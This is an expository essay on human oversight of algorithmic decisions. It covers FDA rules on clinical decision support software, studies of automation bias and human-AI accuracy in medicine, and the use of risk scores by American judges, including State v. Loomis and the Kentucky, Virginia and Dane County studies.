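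- It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

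The first two criteria are about what goes into the software. A program that works from a radiologist's written report can qualify, but one that analyses the scan itself, or a tissue slide, is a device however well it explains its results. Similarly, the FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern.

The third criterion limits who may receive the advice. A program that recommends surgery to a woman with cancer is a device, but one that makes the same recommendation to her surgeon might be exempt. The exemption depends on somebody being able to notice a bad recommendation, and the surgeon has the training to do that, even though the decision is the patient's.

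The fourth criterion in effect substitutes the doctor's review for the FDA's. If she can examine the basis of a recommendation, the law relies on her to protect the patient from the software's mistakes. Otherwise, the software remains a device and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. Unlike the EU's Article 22, which prohibits some automated decisions, the American provision does not stop a program from replacing a doctor's judgment, but such a program loses the exemption.

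Because the criterion is about intention, software can qualify for the exemption even if many doctors accept its recommendations without reviewing them. However, the health secretary can bring an exempt function back under regulation after finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. In making that finding, the secretary must consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice.

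The exemption also does not require doctors to apply the same standard. The FDA's examples of exempt software include sets of standard orders that a developer has tailored to a "clinician preference". Two doctors at one hospital could therefore start from different lists for the same illness. This may be harmless if the lists differ only in layout, but they could also differ in which treatments they include.

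### Single answers and urgent decisions

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), issued in September of that year, explains how the agency interprets the four statutory criteria. Innolitics, a consultancy, reproduces the text on its page *FDA guidance clinical decision support software*. The FDA issued a revision, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Neither version is binding, and the criteria in the statute have not changed.

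| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List of options | Can be exempt | Can be exempt |
| Single recommendation | Device | Still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a particular disease | Device | Treated like a single recommendation |
| Urgent decisions | Fail the criteria on recommendations and on review | Considered only under the criterion on review |
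| Explanation of the method | The algorithm's logic or methods | The general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |

In 2022 the FDA distrusted single answers because of automation bias. It thought a doctor who sees one answer is more likely to accept it, and less likely to look for other information, than one who sees a list. The 2026 guidance still defines automation bias and warns that it increases in urgent situations, but it no longer includes the argument about single answers.

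The change is reasonable when only one option is suitable. If a patient's history rules out every antibiotic but one, a developer who had to produce a list would be adding drugs that the doctor should not prescribe. But the software may have overlooked a suitable drug, and a single recommendation hides that mistake, whereas a list might have reminded the doctor of the alternative.

The FDA has not said how a developer should decide that only one recommendation is "clinically appropriate", as the law firm Covington points out in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion for a product or a whole category. A company whose software gives a single answer therefore has less regulatory certainty than one whose software falls outside the definition of a device.

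The FDA reasons that a doctor making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the software's advice. For example, it does not intend to enforce the device requirements for a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the requirements still apply. They also apply to software that raises an alarm for sepsis or recommends care for acute back pain after an injury. Software that recommends care for chronic back pain might not have to meet them.

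There is no fixed time limit. At an online meeting in March 2026, an official said that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still meet the criterion on review (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, transcript, 2026).

The test is about how urgent the decision is, but a doctor can run out of time for other reasons. The hiring manager spent ten seconds on each low-rated application because she had too many applications. A doctor with a full waiting room may rush through a recommendation about long-term heart risk in the same way, even though the decision could wait a week.

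### Can a doctor review a neural network's output?

A large neural network computes its answer using an enormous number of values learned during training. Neither a doctor nor the developer can find a medical reason in those values. If reviewing the basis of a recommendation meant following the calculation, no such system could qualify.

The FDA does not go that far. It recommends that developers tell the doctor which information the software used, what data it was developed on, how it performed in validation studies, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's record. It also considers it helpful for the doctor to see how the software's logic applied to the patient.

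Two of its examples would fall short. One program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because the doctor does not learn exactly which information it used, whether the training cases resemble her patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The other program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. Doctors who use it know what patient information it used, but cannot see the full studies or which of them best matched the patient.

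The developers of both programs could supply most of this without making the calculation itself understandable. In March, the FDA official said in reply to a question that a large language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its recommendations. The agency has no specific advice on how to test whether a model does this.

A validation study measures how often a system is right about patients in general, but the doctor's job under the statute is to judge a recommendation about an individual. A record of 95 per cent accuracy does not help her recognise the one patient in twenty for whom the system is wrong. This weakens one defence of the approach, which is that a good validation study is a sufficient basis for trusting a neural network because doctors have always used treatments they could not fully explain. For example, they prescribed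 aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen that it did.

A better defence is that the doctor can check the answer without following the calculation. If a language model recommends a drug and cites a guideline, she can read the guideline and compare it with the patient's record. She does not need to know how the model arrived at the drug. In the same way, we can check a guessed solution to an equation by putting the number in, however the person came up with it.

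This is convincing where a guideline covers the case. It is much less convincing where the model's advantage comes from a pattern that no guideline describes, because the doctor then has nothing to compare the answer with. She can best review recommendations that she could have reached herself, and she often needs the software least for those.

Citations also appear to persuade doctors even when the advice is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent alone to 82.6 per cent with a language model. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 34 per cent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 per cent of the time with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the advice 92 per cent of the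 time without a citation but only 35 per cent of the time with one.

Whether supporting citations help the physician depends on how often the model is right when the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right each time. If the model is right on 70, the physician gets about 51 correct answers without citations (0.34 × 70 + 0.92 × 30) and 64 with them (0.77 × 70 + 0.35 × 30). If the model is right on only 40, the physician gets about 69 without citations and 52 with them. Citations help only if the model is right on more than 57. These rates come from different answers, so something besides the citations may explain part of the gap, but physicians who checked the sources carefully should have resisted more than 35 per cent of the wrong advice.

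Other forms of explanation have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. A review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Giving doctors the basis of a recommendation therefore does not guarantee that they will use it to catch errors.

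### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

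| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

When the software's suggestion was correct, it hardly mattered which radiologist read the mammogram. When it was wrong, a very experienced radiologist was more than twice as likely as an inexperienced one to get the rating right. The choice of doctor can therefore be very important for the few patients about whom the software is wrong, even if it makes little difference for most.

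The experiment probably does not show how often this happens in hospitals, because the suggestions did not come from a real product and 30 per cent of the last 40 were wrong. A tool in use should make far fewer mistakes. But a radiologist who almost never sees a mistake may be less alert when one occurs.

Doctors also follow wrong advice from people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors significantly less accurate under either label. A hospital that replaced its software with a second doctor's opinion might therefore still have this problem.

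*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more recent randomised crossover trial, in which pathologists made diagnoses both with and without an AI model. Its results are less alarming because the researchers also knew what the pathologists had concluded without the model. The pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the model's help, and the model was wrong in 120 of them. Their final diagnosis matched the model's wrong one in 93 of those 120 cases, or 77.5 per cent.

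In 81 of the 93 cases where the pathologists agreed with the model's wrong advice, they had also been wrong without it, so the model misled them in only 12. With the model's help, 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right. Without the unassisted diagnoses for comparison, someone counting agreement with wrong advice would have attributed all 93 errors to automation bias.

Hospitals could collect the same information in ordinary work by having doctors record a diagnosis before they see the software's. This would also avoid a problem found in lending, where a loan officer who has seen a score cannot reliably say what she would have decided without it. The extra step takes some time, and a doctor who knows she will see the software's diagnosis next may put less effort into her own.

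### The doctor, the machine and the pair

The trial shows that software can help doctors much more often than it harms them. In the 1970s, Scott Morton made the stronger claim that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. To test that claim, researchers must also measure how well the machine does alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 such experiments from many fields. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a loss of about 2.3 points. The pair did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

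Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up in *AutoAnalysis* on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the experiments and extract the results. The follow-up covers 420 papers and 1,955 measured effects. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

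Some of that loss could come from measurement, since picking the better of two measured averages favours whichever did well by chance. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of experiments had results in the same direction. They support the more modest claim that software usually improves on an unaided person, but not Scott Morton's claim as a general rule.

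A little algebra explains why the stronger claim fails as machines improve. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the software is right. Let *d* be the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she replaces with wrong ones. The accuracy of the pair is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

This is higher than the software's own accuracy, *a*, only if the doctor corrects more answers than she spoils:

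(1 − *a*)*d* > *af*, or *d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

If the software is right 80 per cent of the time, a doctor's review improves accuracy only if she is more than four times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. At 95 per cent she must be more than 19 times as likely, and at 99 per cent more than 99 times. If she catches 40 per cent of the software's errors, she must overrule fewer than one in ten of its correct answers at 80 per cent accuracy, and fewer than about one in 250 at 99 per cent. A doctor whose skill stays the same can therefore improve the results of one version of the software and worsen those of a more accurate version.

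The lung pathology trial seems to be an example. The model was right in 5,144 of the 5,264 cases (97.7 per cent). The pathologists were right in 4,804 (91.3 per cent), if the two groups of correct diagnoses the trial reports are complete. They corrected 26 of the model's errors but were wrong in about 366 cases where it was right. They were more accurate with the model than without it, but would have been more accurate still if they had always agreed with it.

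Randomised trials of language models show a similar pattern with written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent among physicians who could use a language model and 74 per cent among those with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so the physicians who had access to it evidently did not benefit from most of its ability.

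Later trials had better results for the physicians. According to *AI Consilium*, physicians in a second trial by Goh and colleagues managed patients' care better with the model, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion. But neither trial showed that physicians with AI did better than the AI alone.

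*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. The study compared the company's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

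The gap is hard to dismiss because asking questions and ordering tests is closer to a doctor's work than reading a finished summary. But comparing the system with physicians does not measure how well the two would do together. At 83 per cent accuracy, a physician would improve on the system if she were about five times as likely to overrule its wrong answers as its right ones, and nobody can tell from the separate scores whether she would be. In practice, generalists would also refer many of the hardest cases to specialists. A simulated patient cannot refuse a test, leave out an embarrassing symptom or get worse after the wrong treatment.

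### Where to narrow review, and what to keep

One conclusion from these results is that hospitals should narrow human review wherever it lowers accuracy. If a hospital has found that its doctors introduce more errors than they correct when they overrule the software, letting them do so freely harms patients. The hospital could accept the software's diagnosis in routine cases and have a doctor review cases where the software's confidence is low or the data are incomplete. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI divided the work, although other differences between the experiments might explain this.

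The strength of this argument depends on local evidence. A model that is right 98 per cent of the time on one hospital's slides may do worse at another with different equipment or patients, and the doctors there may be better at spotting its errors. In the United States, a developer who intends software to replace a doctor's judgment also loses the exemption for decision support. This is right, because software needs to have been checked if doctors will no longer check its diagnoses.

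The opposing conclusion is that a doctor should stay involved for reasons the experiments largely leave out. One is that she may know facts nobody has recorded. For example, a patient's daughter may mention in the corridor that he has stopped taking his tablets, or the doctor may notice that he is too frightened to answer properly. In an experiment with written cases, the doctor knows only what is in the text, which the software also has. Such experiments therefore fairly test reasoning from a record but leave out one of the main advantages a doctor has at the bedside.

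A supporter of narrower review can answer that the doctor should enter the new fact and run the software again. Often she should, though this makes her responsible for what Simon called intelligence, the search for conditions that matter, and leaves more of the choice to the software. It works less well when she cannot describe what she has noticed or the software cannot use it. A hospital could let doctors overrule the software in those cases, ask them to record why, and later check how often they were right. Without such a check, doctors could use "I know this patient" to justify any departure from the recommendation.

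Consent is a reason to involve a doctor even if the doctor is no more accurate than the software. A correct diagnosis does not settle the treatment, and the patient needs to understand her options and be free to refuse. This is a strong argument for having someone explain the recommendation and listen to her. It is a weaker argument for letting that person overrule the diagnosis, because the patient's values determine which treatment is best for her but not whether she has cancer.

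Patients may also want a person who takes responsibility when something goes wrong. A doctor can explain what she did, apologise and lose her licence. But it is unfair to hold her responsible for advice she had no time or means to check, and doing so may protect the developer and the hospital more than the patient. If a hospital lets software make a diagnosis, it could accept liability itself and name a doctor to handle the patient's questions and complaints. If it wants a doctor to be responsible for the diagnosis, it has to give her enough time and information to disagree, and test periodically whether she notices the software's errors.

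## Risk scores in American criminal courts

Many American courts now give judges a risk score, an estimate based on a person's record of how likely that person is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges see some scores when they set bail, the conditions for release before trial, and others when they sentence someone after a conviction. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never finds out whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime if released.

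Reformers hoped that the scores would make decisions more uniform and keep more low-risk people out of jail. Both outcomes depend on how judges use the scores. In Kentucky and Virginia, the typical judge departed from the recommendations based on the scores more than half the time, and some did so much more often than others.

### From a record to a recommendation

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes Kentucky's pretrial risk score for 2011 to 2013. A court officer answered yes-or-no questions about the defendant, such as whether he had missed court before or had another case pending. The answers added up to between 0 and 24 points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then phoned a judge and gave the level but not the points, so the judge heard "moderate" for a defendant with 6 points or 13, but "high"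 for one with 14.

More than 40 counties use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is based on nine factors. These are mostly past convictions and missed court dates, plus age, and they do not include race or gender. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the PSA gives one score out of six for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime.

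Both tools predict risk, but someone has to decide how much risk justifies which conditions. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes how local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose a table that converts PSA scores into a recommendation. The same scores can therefore lead to a recommendation of release in one county and a stricter recommendation in another.

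In Kentucky, the legislature made this choice, and it used the score to ask judges for far more lenient decisions. A law that took effect in June 2011 recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The recommendation covered 90 per cent of cases, but judges had been granting such release in only 32 per cent. Albright calculates that a threshold matching the judges' existing practice would have been 4 points instead of 14.

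### State v. Loomis

The best-known ruling on sentencing scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, but under the plea agreement the judge could still consider them.

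Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score the risks of pretrial misconduct, any new crime and violent crime, each from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, which suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five years under supervision.

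Loomis argued that using the scores had violated his constitutional right to due process in three ways:

- He could not check that the information behind his sentence was accurate, because Northpointe treats the calculation as a trade secret.
- He had a right to an individual sentence, but COMPAS predicts how groups of similar people behave.
- COMPAS takes gender into account.

The court rejected all three. On accuracy, it noted that the report listed 21 questions with the answers for Loomis, including 12 earlier arrests, so he could correct any mistakes and argue that the score was wrong. This only partly answers the objection, because Loomis could confirm that he had 12 arrests but not find out how much they had raised his score or whether they should have. OQ, the woman refused a loan in Germany, had the same problem with her credit score, and the EU's court responded by strengthening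 her right to an explanation.

The court accepted that group data would be a problem if a score decided the sentence. It cited the corrections department's warning that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even without a violent offence. But it thought a score could help a judge reach an individual sentence if the judge also weighed everything else. On gender, it reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored the difference would misjudge both. Loomis had not argued that COMPAS denied him equal protection of the law, though that argument might have been a better challenge.

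Judges in Wisconsin may consider a COMPAS score, but they may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the determining factor in deciding whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

The court also required a written warning in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. The warning has to list these limits and should tell the judge that:

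- Northpointe has not disclosed how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and tools need regular monitoring as populations change.
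- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

### Informing a sentence without determining it

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. Judges may consider COMPAS, she wrote, but may not rely on it. The distinction is clear when a judge has many strong reasons for a sentence and mentions the score in passing, but much less clear in a close case.

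Suppose a judge finds the reasons for prison and for probation evenly balanced, then chooses prison because the defendant's risk score is high. The judge can list other factors that support prison, but would have chosen probation without the score. If this counts as the score determining the sentence, judges may use scores only when the scores don't change the outcome. If it doesn't, a score can decide the cases in which the judge is least sure.

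The requirement for independent support could work as a compromise. Factors other than the score must be enough to justify the sentence, but the score may help the judge choose between two justifiable sentences. This would stop a judge from imprisoning someone because of a score alone, but two people with similar crimes and histories could still receive different sentences because their scores differ.

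One of the uses that the court approved has a similar difficulty. A judge may use a low score to divert an offender from prison to an alternative, but may not use a score to determine whether someone is imprisoned. If two offenders would otherwise both go to prison and only the one with the low score gets the alternative, the other goes to prison partly because of a high score. The rule is more lenient than one that sends people to prison for high scores, since nobody ends up worse off than without the tool, but the score still affects who is imprisoned.

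In Loomis's case, the court avoided these questions by finding that the judge had given the scores "little or no weight". It relied mainly on the judge's later statement that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without them. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But a judge who has seen a score cannot reliably know what he would have decided without it, and this judge was responding to a request to redo a sentence he had imposed himself. If such a statement is enough, few defendants will be able to show that a score determined their sentence.

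### Does a warning change what a judge does?

Loomis's case gives some reason to doubt that warnings change how judges use risk scores. His presentence report already warned that the scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender is incarcerated, but the judge still named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court treated the warning as evidence that the judge had understood the tools' limits, but it could equally be evidence that a judge can easily read a warning and then disregard it.

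The required warnings also include no instructions for adjusting a score. Told that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders, one judge might treat a Black defendant's 8 as a 7, another might treat it as a 5, and a third might ignore it. The warnings could therefore make sentences depend more on the judge, even if every judge took them seriously.

The evidence on COMPAS was mixed. A 2007 review for California's prison system found little evidence that it measured the risk of reoffending. A 2010 study, also for California, found that its general score reached a conventional standard of 0.70, usually taken to mean that a person who reoffended would have a higher score than a person who did not 70 per cent of the time. Its violence score did not reach that standard. An analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants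 as higher-risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputed this finding. A trial judge who reads only a paragraph about these disagreements in a report cannot resolve them.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have gone beyond a warning and required judges to explain on the record the strengths, weaknesses and relevance of the tool in each case. That would at least give an appeal court something to review. But she also pointed out that the court had refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe, and that the justices had then repeatedly asked how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Judges in busy trial courts are unlikely to be better informed.

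An experiment could test whether the warnings work. Researchers would give judges the same case files with either a high or a low score, and add the warnings to a random half. Suppose a high score adds ten months to the average sentence without the warnings. If it still adds ten months with them, the warnings have not changed the score's influence. If it adds only two, they have greatly reduced it, though researchers would still have to ask whether two months is the right amount.

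### Kentucky judges after the 2011 law

The Kentucky law asked judges to follow a recommendation instead of warning them about it. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, compared bail decisions before and after the law took effect. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. Judges then began to return to their old habits, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared.

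The effect on who left jail was smaller still. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put the rise in the release rate at 4 percentage points, compared with 37 if judges had followed every recommendation. One likely reason for the gap between 13 and 4 is that many people who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), which published the brief, the median judge followed the recommendation to release without money bail for only 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants.

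Judges had to give a reason for overriding, but a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. Justice Abrahamson wanted a much fuller explanation from judges in Wisconsin.

Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. This is usually impossible because courts introduce both together, but Kentucky's judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before June 2011, so the law gave them no new prediction. Albright compared the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation, in about 131,000 cases. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a baseline of 31 per cent.

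Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the threshold. After the law, those below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. But the gap had already been 6.5 points before the law, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high". That leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40 per cent on a low baseline of 16 per cent. The law also obliged officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which they had apparently done in only about 80 per cent of cases before. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised lenient decisions near the threshold by 30 to 40 per cent.

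Why would advice with no new information change so many decisions? Albright's explanation is that it protects the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public sees a mistake. If the judge sets money bail and the person stays in jail, nobody can tell whether it was necessary. Write *m* for the chance of misconduct after release without money bail and *M* for the cost of that misconduct to the judge's reputation. Let *d* be the chance that money bail keeps the person in jail, and *D* the judge's cost from jailing someone. In Albright's model, the judge requires money bail when

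*dD* < *mM*

Suppose *d* is 0.5, *D* is 3, *m* is 0.2 and *M* is 10. The judge's expected loss is 1.5 from money bail and 2 from release, so the judge requires money bail. If a recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, *M* might fall to 6. The expected loss from release is then only 1.2, so the judge releases the defendant without changing the estimate of risk.

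techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024) describes interviews in which Esthappan found that judges cared a great deal about how their decisions would reflect on them. They often deferred to the score when a charge seemed to come from poverty or addiction, because a mistake would do their reputation little harm. Some also used scores to save time, since the hearings often last less than five minutes.

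### The same recommendation, a wider gap

In Kentucky, the recommendation was the same for all defendants with the same score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that Black defendants still gained less from it than white defendants with identical scores, which widened the gap in lenient bail between the two groups. This was mainly because judges with more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation. The summary of the 2025 version no longer mentions this result and focuses on the average effect.

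A simplified example shows how this can happen even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Two counties each have one judge. Before the recommendation, both judges grant release without money bail to 30 per cent of low-risk defendants. Afterwards, the judge in county A grants it to 70 per cent and the judge in county B to 40 per cent. County A is home to 80 per cent of white defendants, and county B to 80 per cent of Black defendants.

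| | 100 white defendants | 100 Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| In county A | 80 | 20 |
| In county B | 20 | 80 |
| Lenient bail before the recommendation | 30 | 30 |
| Lenient bail after it | 64 | 46 |

Both groups are better off, but there is now an 18-point gap between them where there was none before. Someone who examined only the score would find nothing wrong with it, and someone who examined either judge alone would find equal treatment. The legislature would have to compare the judges to find the cause. Training each judge to treat their own defendants alike would not remove the gap, because each judge already does.

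The real judges may also have treated defendants unequally. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) covered 192,758 defendants and 563 judges. The Intercept reports its finding that judges overrode the recommendation for moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Such overrides need a different remedy, such as reviewing the reasons a particular judge gives.

A gap alone does not prove that the recommendation was a bad idea. In the example, withdrawing the recommendation would restore equality by putting 34 white and 16 Black defendants back on money bail. It would be better to find out why the judge in county B follows the recommendation less often, and then either persuade that judge or limit overrides. The principle of treating like cases alike is a reason to do one or the other, but the legislature cannot use it to decide whether 70 or 40 per cent is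 closer to the right answer.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia began using risk scores earlier, testing them in the late 1990s and adopting them statewide in 2002, partly to reduce its prison population. The score identifies people convicted of felonies whom a judge might safely divert from prison. As in Kentucky, judges are free to disagree, and the median judge diverted only about 40 per cent of those recommended.

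Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how sentencing changed when the state adopted the scores. Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones, but the researchers detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In a 2019 version of the paper, they also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, much as judges did in Kentucky.

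When the judges departed from the scores, they tended to be lenient with young defendants, who often have high scores because young people reoffend more. Such a judge may agree with the prediction and still think that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime. Sentencing has several purposes, and a risk score is relevant to only some of them. The failure to reduce reoffending therefore does not show that the judges were making mistakes, because they may have been pursuing another purpose that the law allows.

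But if youth is a good reason for leniency, that leniency should not depend on the judge. *Judging Risk* found that Virginia judges varied widely in how they used the scores, and a survey showed that they disagreed about using risk assessment in sentencing at all. One judge could give a 19-year-old with a high score a shorter sentence because of their age, while another could give the score its full effect. In a lecture summarised in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), Stevenson also reported racial disparities both in the scores and in how judges applied them.

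### The randomised trial in Dane County

Studies that compare decisions before and after a reform have to rule out the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Kosuke Imai and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. Over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, court staff numbered cases in order of arrival, and the judge saw the PSA only for even-numbered cases. The judge then either required cash bail or released the person on a "signature bond", a promise to return that requires no deposit.

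*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* reports that showing the judge the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found no significant improvement in the accuracy of those decisions. A decision counted as accurate if the judge required cash bail from someone who would otherwise have missed court or committed a crime, or did not require it from someone who would have done neither. The analysis also found that following the PSA's recommendations automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own.

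The judge and the tool often disagreed. When the judge did not see the PSA, he or she chose a signature bond in 74.8 per cent of cases, made up of 54.1 per cent in which the PSA also recommended a signature bond and 20.7 per cent in which it recommended cash bail. Dane County's recommendations were thus often stricter than the judge's decisions, whereas Kentucky's were far more lenient than its judges' decisions. Overriding the algorithm can therefore mean jailing more people in one place and fewer in another.

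This study had the most rigorous design of the four but the narrowest scope. The case study drawn from it covers only one judge, so it cannot show whether judges differ in how they respond to the PSA. To explore that possibility, *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) had to reassign the real cases to simulated judges. A simulation can show why the mix of judges might matter for the result of a trial, but measuring how much judges differ requires data from real courts.

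### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that the usual answer to worries about a risk score, that a judge makes the decision, is often worse than useless. Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by machines, as the EU's Article 22 does. Others require that officials keep discretion to depart from the algorithm, as the Wisconsin court did in *Loomis*. A third group requires the human contribution to be meaningful, as the British test does.

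All of these policies assume that people can oversee an algorithm effectively. Green argues that the evidence is against this. People often follow bad advice, override good advice, and respond to the same advice differently for different groups. They may also lack the time to do better, since overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Hindi 2025, in *Green*).

The second part of the argument is that oversight policies make dubious tools acceptable without improving them. An agency that can defend a dubious tool by pointing to the human who makes the final decision has less reason to fix or abandon it. Such policies also shift blame from the people who chose and built the algorithm to the person who uses it.

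*Loomis* fits this description quite well. Northpointe did not sentence anybody. The corrections department had said the scores were not for deciding whether to imprison someone. The judge said the scores had made no difference to the sentence, and the supreme court relied on future judges to heed its warnings. If a score did lengthen somebody's sentence, each of these parties could explain why it was not responsible. Wisconsin kept using the tool, which it had chosen for the whole state in 2012 and had still not validated on its own population in 2016.

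Green proposes that institutions, rather than individual overseers, should have the main responsibility for oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency would need democratic approval before using the tool.

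Wisconsin would have had to validate COMPAS locally and test how judges used it before including it in any presentence report. The state might also have had to explain why it needed a secret formula. Justice Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS. A simple public formula with the same accuracy would have removed Loomis's complaint about trade secrets.

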